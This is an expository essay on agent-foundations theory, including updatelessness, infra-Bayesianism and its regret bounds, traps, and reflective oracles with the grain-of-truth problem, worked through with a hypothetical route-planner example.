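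The figure of one half was also luck. If a logical inductor's early price for "even" had been 1 cent, the agent would have expected to lose 8.90 dollars each week by paying, so it would have refused. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible" and its judgements basically arbitrary.

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent whose actions depend on more of what it later learns benefits from that knowledge but loses some of the advantage of a firm commitment. One reply is that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, since it can react to each fact in whatever way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto answers that he already had this version in mind, and that the earlier self must still use its prior to decide which facts should affect which actions.

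A commenter on the post illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm if the other gives way. For example, two planners' vans meet at a single-lane bridge, where going first is worth $1$, giving way $0$, and a collision $-5$. If one planner believes there is a 0.9 probability that its rival would give way to a van that never stops, then never stopping has expected utility $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$, and the planner commits to it. If the other planner has the same prior, it makes the same commitment and the vans collide.

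Demski and colleagues answer the worry about learning by arguing that a UDT agent often behaves as if it had updated. They change the mugging so that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then pay if the probability of heads, given those tosses, is below 10/11. After seven heads in ten tosses, that probability is 2/3, and paying gains about 27 dollars on average. After ten heads in ten tosses, it is 11/12, and paying loses 83 cents on average, so the agent refuses.

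In a second version, the chance of the reward depends on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should now pay even after ten heads, because each payment raises the chance of the reward by enough to outweigh the cost. In both versions, the agent uses the evidence from the practice tosses if and only if Omega does.

More generally, a UDT agent acts as if it had updated on its observations whenever its response to the present situation barely affects how well it does in other situations or how likely those situations are. Most of a route planner's decisions are like this, since its reward on a dry day doesn't depend on what it would have done in snow.

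This seems a good answer for evidence such as coin tosses, but it doesn't help an agent whose prior wrongly relates the practice tosses to the real one. Open-minded updatelessness, which Demski has defended since 2024, allows some changes to the probabilities without a full update on the evidence. For instance, an agent might correct its prior when it discovers that the coin is fair, but not when it sees the coin land heads. Someone would still have to specify which discoveries justify a correction. The 2025 theorems assume a fixed prior, so they don't cover an agent that makes such corrections.

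### When thinking counts as an observation

Demski and colleagues want a UDT agent to treat the results of its own thinking as it treats practice tosses. This requires a list of what the agent might "observe" by thinking for longer. They propose using the agent's complete set of beliefs as the observation. A logical inductor's beliefs are prices, so a policy would assign an action to every possible list of prices. But a sentence that states all of a logical inductor's prices on a given day is far longer than any sentence it has priced by then, so the agent has no probability for it.

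Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction", which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, fills the gap. It divides sentences into small ones, which the traders buy and sell, and large ones, whose prices can take any value without giving a trader unlimited profits. Let $\mathbb{Q}_n$ be the inductor's price list on day $n$, and let $Q[\varphi]$ be the price of $\varphi$ on a particular list $Q$. Eisenstat sets the large prices so that, on day $n-1$,

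$$P_{n-1}(\varphi \mid \mathbb{Q}_n = Q) = Q[\varphi]$$

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_{Q} P_{n-1}(\mathbb{Q}_n = Q)\, Q[\varphi]$$

Suppose the planner today assigns probability 0.8 to "the replacement visits every address", and tomorrow's list will assign it either 0.9 or 0.5. The second equation holds if the planner gives the list with 0.9 a probability of 0.75 and the list with 0.5 a probability of 0.25. If the list with 0.9 arrives, the planner moves from 0.8 to 0.9 by ordinary conditioning. A change of mind that came from thinking then has the form of a Bayesian update, with the list as the observation.

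The construction rounds prices so that only finitely many lists are possible each day. Its two equations are also too weak. An agent that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's satisfies both, but it gives probability 0 to any change. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions. One is that the expectation of a sum should equal the sum of the expectations. Another, from Soto, is that an agent confident that every number has some property should be as confident that each particular number has it, even if the sentence saying so is long. They conjecture that conditions like these would allow a version of UDT 1.0 for agents with limited computing time, but they have not proved it.

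### Letting the error shrink

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed note published online in 2026, takes on the assumption that the agent knows the value of a choice it can't predict. Suppose Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof uses that assumption only once, so the error passes straight through to the end:

$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid a_m) \le \max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a) + \varepsilon$$

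The planner that expected 0.84 when the best pair was worth 0.9 has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.06, so no patch can seem more than 0.06 better than leaving itself unchanged. This bound follows easily from the original proof and makes the theorem much less sensitive to small shortfalls from the optimum.

The note then argues that the error shrinks with experience. It uses Oesterheld and colleagues' agents, which must keep testing any hypothesis that promises more than they expect to earn. Over many rounds, the average shortfall from the best pair tends to zero. If the best pair beats every other by at least 0.2, for example, an average shortfall of 0.01 means the agent chose a worse pair in at most 5% of rounds. Similar arguments cover mistakes about which response is best and about the agent's own procedure.

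Errors can continue forever even if their average falls to zero, for example when errors of a fixed size occur only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One such round is enough for a planner to install a permanent, harmful patch.

The main theorem in *Tiling Without Omniscience* also needs assumptions about the problem. A single Monday action must be best whichever road the planner takes on Tuesday, which again excludes the button problem. The probabilities the planner assigns to the roads must also not depend on which van it loads. Suppose the large van succeeds with probability 0.9 on the north road and 0.2 on the south, and the small van with 0.8 and 0.1. The large van is better on either road. But if the planner expects to go south with the large van and north with the small one, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and loads the small van. The note proposes avoiding this second assumption by either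 accepting a weaker kind of optimality or requiring the agent to explore.

Demski has since moved away from the search for a perfect decision theory. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, where he is a mentor, he now studies trust between logical inductors that update in the ordinary way, hoping to get closer to what happens in AI companies. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI. The 2025 paper's definition of trust already allows this, since the two agents need not be the same program at different times. The first inductor must decide when to leave the second one's conclusions unchanged, and the two may have started from different priors.

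## What if the truth lies outside every hypothesis the agent can consider?

Two agents that start from different priors may disagree for a long time, and both may be wrong. If an agent's prior excludes the truth, the agent can keep losing while remaining confident.

Suppose a route planner gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the north road: that it is clear each day with probability 0.9, and that it is clear each day with probability 0.1. In fact the road is clear for 1 day, jammed for 2, clear for 4, jammed for 8 and so on. Each day the planner can bet on whether the road will be clear or jammed. A correct bet wins 1 dollar and a wrong one loses 4, so the planner bets whenever it is more than 80% sure.

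In the first 31 days, the road is clear on 21 and jammed on 10. Bayes' rule now gives odds of $9^{11}$ to 1, or about 31 billion to 1, in favour of the first hypothesis. The road then jams for 32 days. The planner loses its bets on the first 11 days, sits out one day when its hypotheses are tied, and wins on the other 20. It loses 24 dollars over the run, although it expects to gain about 50 cents per bet when it is confident. It loses another 42 dollars in the next run and 88 in the one after that.

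The doubling runs come from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025), where the reasoner can consider every possible bias instead of only two. This doesn't help much, because at the end of each run the reasoner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that will not occur at all during the next run.

### Why the truth is usually missing

The designers could add a hypothesis for doubling runs, but other patterns would still be missing. An agent has to work out what its hypotheses predict, so it cannot use a hypothesis that needs more computation than the agent has. Gelb calls this irreflexivity. A world that contains the agent, or a rival of the same kind, is at least as complex as the agent.

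*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the grain-of-truth problem, which can arise when two learners interact. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside the class. If Bob uses a strategy outside the class, Alice's assumption about him is false.

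Gelb argues that a self-modifying agent always faces this problem, because it needs a model of itself to judge a change to itself, and that model cannot be perfect.

A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes identify a process that it could not simulate. Suppose a process labels every network with a number, and the agent has two hypotheses: the number is the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the largest group with no connections between them. Both sizes are hard to calculate in general, but the agent can tell which hypothesis is right by asking for the label of one fully connected network. A participant in the same discussion accepted this but called such cases contrived, arguing that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact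 description of the universe. That seems right for a planner in a real city, though it makes realizability implausible rather than logically impossible.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, proposed a remedy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In the simplest form of infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means the set includes every mixture of its members, and "closed" means it includes its boundary.

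On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The matching credal set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1, whatever that distribution predicts about the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian could average all these distributions into one, but the average would make definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. If those bits come from a process too complex for the agent to compute, the predictions may be badly wrong.

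Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where there is no good basis for any particular probability. An infra-Bayesian agent deals with it by assuming the worst that its hypothesis allows. For a credal set $\Psi$, it chooses

$$\arg\max_a\ \min_{\mu \in \Psi}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[u \mid a]$$

It can also have several hypotheses $\Psi_i$ with ordinary prior weights $w_i$. It then takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results:

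$$\sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in \Psi_i} \mathbb{E}_\mu[u \mid a]$$

Suppose the planner can take a parcel to a depot each day for a sure payment of 0.5, or attempt a home delivery that pays 1 if it succeeds. It knows only that the home delivery succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, which may change from day to day. A Bayesian planner that considers every probability in this range equally likely values the home delivery at 0.6 and attempts it. The infra-Bayesian planner uses the lowest probability in the range, values the home delivery at 0.4, and goes to the depot. Over a hundred days, the infra-Bayesian planner earns on average 10 more than the Bayesian if the true probability is always 0.4, and 30 less if it is always 0.8.

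If this is the planner's only hypothesis, no record of other people's successful home deliveries will change its mind, because tomorrow's probability could still be 0.4. To learn anything, it needs a second, narrower hypothesis, such as a range from 0.6 to 0.8. If that hypothesis has weight $w$, the home delivery is worth $0.4(1-w) + 0.6w$, which exceeds 0.5 when $w$ is greater than 0.5.

Gelb uses a betting game to show how worst-case choice protects an agent. Omega, the powerful predictor from counterfactual mugging, knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and picks one to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. He wins 1.10 dollars for a correct answer and loses 1 dollar for a wrong one, and he may refuse to bet. Whichever question Omega asks, Bob must give yes or no a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting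 on the likelier answer. But Omega can predict what he will answer to each question. The chance that both of his answers are right is only 1/4, and in all other cases Omega can ask a question that he gets wrong. His true expected gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.10 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = -0.475$$

Bob could avoid this by believing that his answer affects which answer is correct, but that would be an odd belief about cause and effect. An infra-Bayesian, whom Gelb calls Ingrid, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might pick the question. Betting is worth −0.475 in the worst case and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses.

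Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, because at least one of the agent's partial descriptions must still be true. A hypothesis that rules nothing out is always true, but under it the planner is guaranteed only the sure payment from the depot.

### Why updating needs an offset

An agent that updates a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in it, can end up rejecting its own plan. The 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism shows this with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails".

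- In COPY, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, and it cannot randomise. If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. It must still choose what to say after heads. In each sum below, the first term comes from the coin landing heads and the second from tails.

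| Plan for heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads and the agent updates each environment by Bayes' rule, the second terms disappear and both plans have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The update discards the fact that the agent would have done better in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS if the coin had landed tails, and this fact determines which environment is the worst case.

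Kosoy and Appel's solution is to store the second term. Each member of the set becomes a distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it gives a utility function $u$ the value

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[u] + b$$

An infradistribution is a set of such objects that meets some further conditions. When the agent observes an event, it keeps only the part of $\mu$ in which the event happens, and adds to $b$ the expected utility of the part it has removed:

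$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[u \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{event does not happen})\big]$$

After heads, COPY has an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS an offset of 0.25, so the agent gets the same values as in the table and still says "tails". Each environment's scale reflects how probable the observation was in that environment. A final step rescales the set without changing which action is best.

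In this scheme, the agent's beliefs depend on its goals. To calculate the offset, the agent needs to know its utility function and what it would have done if the coin had landed tails. An agent that rewrote its utility function would therefore also change how it learns from what it sees.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, Omega shows the agent two boxes. One is transparent and contains 1,000 dollars. The other is opaque and contains a million dollars if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that the agent would take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the money is already in place and the transparent box adds 1,000 dollars either way. But agents that take both boxes leave with 1,000 dollars, and those that take only the opaque box leave with a million.

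As with counterfactual mugging, the standard model of an environment cannot directly represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore use a credal set that lets Omega make either prediction, and give the agent infinite utility if the prediction is false. They call this the Nirvana trick.

| The agent takes | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
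|---|---|---|---|
| The opaque box | 1,000,000 | Infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Because infinite utility is never the worst case, the agent plans as if Omega will predict correctly, and it takes only the opaque box. Without the rule, the opaque box alone would be worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent would take both. An agent that faces a perfect predictor never sees a false prediction, so its experience cannot refute the rule.

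Kosoy admits on AXRP that the infinite utility was originally ad hoc. In a later version, a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent makes the same choice.

The method requires what Kosoy calls pseudocausality, which means that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the 1,000 dollars behind if it saw that box full. Even if the agent would do so, the worst case is that Omega wrongly predicts otherwise and leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing shows the prediction to be false. A small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction would solve the problem.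 Some deliberate randomness in the agent's actions would too, though Kosoy considers this remedy "a little hacky".

Within this limit, Kosoy expects an agent that faces such a problem repeatedly and has a suitable hypothesis to converge to the payoff that updateless decision theory would earn. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works through several versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and states a theorem relating good performance in the learning problem to good performance in the original puzzle.

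### How fast can such an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that acts for $T$ rounds. Each hypothesis $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ of possible outcomes to every action $a$. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in the set that the true hypothesis assigns, and it may take everything the agent has done so far into account. The agent's regret is

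$$T \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

The first term is what an agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known $M$ from the start, but not what nature would pick. Comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight would be more demanding, but Appel and Kosoy cite a result showing that, for some problems of this kind, regret by that standard grows exponentially with episode length.

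Their main tool is the decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapt from work on ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that tries an action should either earn a good reward or learn something that rules out a hypothesis. The coefficient measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up while its forecasts remain within a distance $\varepsilon$ of hypotheses it cannot rule out. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and good enough forecasts are available, there is a learner whose regret grows at most like $T^c$ for some fixed $c < 1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no such learner exists. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not always match. When the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, for example, the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$, ignoring forecasting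 errors.

The forecasts come from a prediction market, an idea Appel and Kosoy take partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall far outside its credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can make money forever, so the forecasts can't stay far outside the credal set of a true hypothesis. With a thousand hypotheses, there is a 99% probability that the total squared error over all rounds is at most about 12.

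Another bettor, a pessimist, makes money when the market overestimates the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an action pays at least 0.7 on average, and it actually pays 0.8. A market that keeps forecasting 0.9 is fully consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent would keep expecting more than it gets. The pessimist's bets push the forecast down.

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to reinforcement learning in episodes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret over $T$ episodes is at most

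$$\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\, T}$$

The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. With a hundred times as many episodes, the average shortfall per episode falls by a factor of 10 under the new bound, and by less than 5 under the old one. The new bound is still large, at about $632\sqrt{T}$ for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. The total reward in an episode is roughly between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing until $T$ exceeds 400,000 episodes. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use.

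### What a computer can learn in reasonable time

Kosoy and Pathak address the problem of speed for a simpler task called a robust bandit. In a bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", whose payoffs it has to learn. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm.

In their version, arms and outcomes are points in a ball, which may have many dimensions. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connects each arm with its average outcome. For the planner, an arm might be a way to divide the vans between two roads, and an outcome might be the delay on each road. A hypothesis could specify the total delay for each division but not how much of it falls on each road.

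Their first algorithm keeps a region of outcomes that its experience so far supports. In each block of $n$ rounds, it plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward within that region and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region. This can happen only roughly $\log n$ times, and each time adds at most about $n$ to the regret. In the remaining blocks, the average is accurate to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so these blocks together add about $T/\sqrt{n}$. The two contributions balance at $n = T^{2/3}$.

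With a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and total regret is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. To save time, a second algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes are clearly inconsistent with the current region. Its regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 in this example. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Both algorithms run in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the weaker bound mostly by themselves, and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to $\sqrt{T}$.

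Small changes make the problem much harder. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. This exception is awkward because the possible probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

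### A first implementation and the price of caution

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, describes what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems in which actions have no lasting effects. As a check, they first gave it only ordinary probabilities in four bandit problems, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

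They then gave it two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one pair of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. This shows only a limited advantage over Bayesian agents, since Aryal and colleagues point out that one with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

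The learner also solved a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box, either 0 or 10 dollars in the opaque one, and a predictor that is right with probability $\alpha$. Taking only the opaque box pays $10\alpha$ dollars on average and taking both pays $1 + 10(1-\alpha)$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, which is where the learner switched. But it already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, so this tested its decision rule and not its learning.

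The last experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000 each time the agent uses it. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, while each Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

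| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior in risky worlds, and far better than one with a very wrong prior. But in safe worlds, its regret equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times. If one treats the medians as averages, which is only a rough approximation, the Bayesian that expects 1% does better overall when fewer than about 6% of worlds are risky. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

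### Is worst-case choice too cautious?

These results support a common objection to infra-Bayesianism. Most of the world is not adversarial, so an agent that always assumes the worst will pass up many good opportunities.

Appel and Kosoy's answer follows from their definition of regret. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them must earn about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose each home delivery succeeds with probability 0.7. The hypothesis that this probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8 is then true, and so is the hypothesis that it lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The first guarantees the planner only the 0.5 from the depot, but the second guarantees 0.6 from home deliveries, so the planner must average at least about 0.6 over time. If it also considers the hypothesis that the probability is exactly 0.7, it must average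 about 0.7. The agent therefore loses little in the long run when the world is favourable, provided that it has hypotheses precise enough to describe how the world is favourable.

This partly answers the objection. In the trap experiment, the designers gave the agent no prior over safe and risky worlds, so it guarded against risk even in the safe ones. The theory leaves designers to decide when to assign probabilities and when to plan for the worst case. The answer also depends on the planner having many rounds to test the favourable hypothesis and give it up if the deliveries fail, so it does not apply to a choice the planner can make only once.

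### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake a trap. Suppose the planner can permanently install one of two replacements, A or B. In one possible world, A delivers on time every day and B leaves the vans parked forever, and in another the roles are reversed. If the planner installs either one, it may never make another delivery. If it keeps its present program, which succeeds with probability 0.7, it loses an average of 0.3 per day compared with a planner that knew which replacement was good. Unless it can test the replacements safely, its regret in the worse of the two worlds grows in proportion to time whatever it does.

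Worst-case choice at least gives a clear recommendation here, to keep the present program. But a planner that follows this rule will never improve itself unless it has a hypothesis that guarantees a replacement is better.

Traps are a central difficulty for Kosoy's wider research programme, set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The programme aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove that a particular AI design is aligned with its users' goals. Kosoy compares such a proof to a proof that a cryptographic protocol is secure, which does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password but shows designers which assumptions they need to check.

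The programme starts from AIXI's shortcomings. Because AIXI considers all computable environments, including those with traps, it has no regret bound. Even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard when there are traps, including when there are only a few simple hypotheses. Other agents make traps hard to avoid because they remember what the agent has done, so an agent that breaks a rival's trust may be unable to restore it.

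Infra-Bayesianism addresses a different problem on the list, non-realizability. Appel and Kosoy's bounds avoid the problem of traps because they require a true hypothesis to hold in every round, whatever the agent did before. If one bad installation could leave the vans parked forever, every true hypothesis would have to allow for parked vans on any later day, which would weaken the guarantee.

Partial hypotheses are meant to help an agent reason about itself without a perfect model, but they do not make a bad self-modification reversible. They also describe the world in terms of the agent's own actions and observations, which gives the agent a special place in it. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, discussed in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is intended to remove that special place.

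## How can an agent have beliefs about a world that contains it?

If a route planner shares the roads with a copy of itself that jams the north road whenever the planner expects that road to be clear, the traffic it has to forecast depends on its own forecast. An infra-Bayesian planner could leave the traffic unspecified and plan for the worst case, but it would then lose whatever it might have predicted about the copy.

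### Programs that simulate each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they differ. Both players are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's code.

If each player predicts the other by running its code, neither ever chooses, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. A better method of prediction wouldn't help. If the first player is going to choose heads and the second can work this out, the second will choose tails. But the first can work that out too, so it will choose tails, which contradicts the assumption.

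Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop, does not solve the problem. A player with such a device can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, another player with the same device. A program also cannot always predict itself, since it could be written to predict its next action and then do the opposite.

Bayesian players face a similar regress. As with Alice and Bob, the first player's best reply may be missing from the list of policies that the second considers. The designers can add it, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that this changes the second player's beliefs and perhaps its best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's list. The designers need a list that already contains the best replies of players whose beliefs are about the policies on that list.

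Some small lists of policies contain the best reply for a Bayesian who believes the other player's policy is on the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy on the list cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no set round, so it defects only after the other player does. A Bayesian who believes in this list will cooperate until it thinks the other player is likely to defect soon, and then defect forever, which is also a policy on the list. If we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on the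 list.

### An oracle that can answer at random

A reflective oracle is a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it. A query is a pair $(M, p)$, where $M$ is a program and $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $M$ always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes with probability

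$$\Pr[O(M,p) = \text{yes}] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Pr[M = 1] > p \\ 0 & \text{if } \Pr[M = 1] < p \\ \text{any value from 0 to 1} & \text{if } \Pr[M = 1] = p \end{cases}$$

The third case prevents a contradiction. Let $M$ output 1 if the north road is clear, and let the copy jam the road whenever the oracle answers yes to $(M, \tfrac12)$. If the oracle always answered yes, the road would never be clear, and the answer should have been no. If it always answered no, the road would always be clear, and the answer should have been yes. But if it answers yes half the time, the road is clear with probability $\tfrac12$, which is exactly the threshold at which the oracle may answer at random.

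In matching pennies, these random answers produce the players' strategies. Let $u(H)$ and $u(T)$ be what a player expects to win with heads and with tails, given how the other player behaves. Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(H) - u(T) + 1}{2}$$

The player's helper outputs 1 with probability greater than one half exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and plays heads if the answer is yes.

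Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the two players choose heads. The first player wins with probability $s_2$ if it plays heads and $1 - s_2$ if it plays tails, so its helper outputs 1 with probability $s_2$. Similarly, the second player's helper outputs 1 with probability $1 - s_1$. If $s_1$ were above one half, the oracle would answer no to the second player, which would then always play tails. Then $s_2$ would be zero, so the first player would always play tails, contradicting the assumption. A value of $s_1$ below one half also leads to a contradiction, so the only solution is $s_1 = s_2 = \tfrac12$. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

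The oracle sometimes randomizes with unequal odds. Suppose the first player wins only 50 cents when both choose tails, and nothing else changes. The first player must still play heads half the time, but it is indifferent between heads and tails only if the second plays heads with probability 1/3. The second player's helper is exactly at the threshold of one half, and the oracle answers yes with probability 1/3.

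Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. A game with several equilibria therefore has several possible oracles. At the single-lane bridge, where going first is worth 1, giving way 0 and a collision −5, the first planner's van goes ahead under one oracle and the second's under another. Under a third, each van goes with probability 1/6, so they collide on average once in 36 meetings. The result requires both planners to use the same oracle, but their reasoning doesn't determine which one.

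### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the proof for Christiano and colleagues' reflective probabilities. It begins by giving every query a probability of the answer yes, and every program a probability of outputting 1. Most such assignments contradict themselves, so the proof defines a set of corrected assignments for each one:

- A query's new probability is 1 if the program's old probability is above $p$, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is equal.
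- A program's new probability follows from its next step of computation. If it tosses a coin, for instance, its new probability is the average of the probabilities for the two programs that it could become. If it consults the oracle, the average uses the old probability of a yes.

A reflective oracle is an assignment that belongs to its own set of corrections. Kakutani's theorem again guarantees that one exists, because the rule allows every value when the queried probability equals the threshold.

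This proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues give a program that finds one in the limit. At stage $k$, it works with a table of answers to the first $k$ queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects the table if the results already contradict it. Otherwise it tries to extend the table to one more query, and it backtracks if no extension survives. It can return to each stage only finitely many times, so the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

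A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to it. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but there may be no way to tell how close the guess is. The method is also too slow to be practical, since the first ten queries alone have $1{,}025^{10}$ possible tables, which is more than $10^{30}$.

### A class that contains its own best replies

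A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the agent actually faces. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior about the others has a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best replies of Bayesian agents whose priors give positive probability to every policy in the class.

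Leike and colleagues solve this problem by fixing one reflective oracle and considering every environment that a program with access to that oracle can generate. This class includes all computable environments, and they prove that it also includes Bayesian agents whose beliefs cover the whole class.

First, it can average over the whole class. Some programs in the class never stop on certain inputs, so their output probabilities add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. A program can then estimate an output's completed probability by querying whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten such queries narrow it down to an interval of length 1/1,024. The completed average is itself in the class, so the oracle handles it like any other program.

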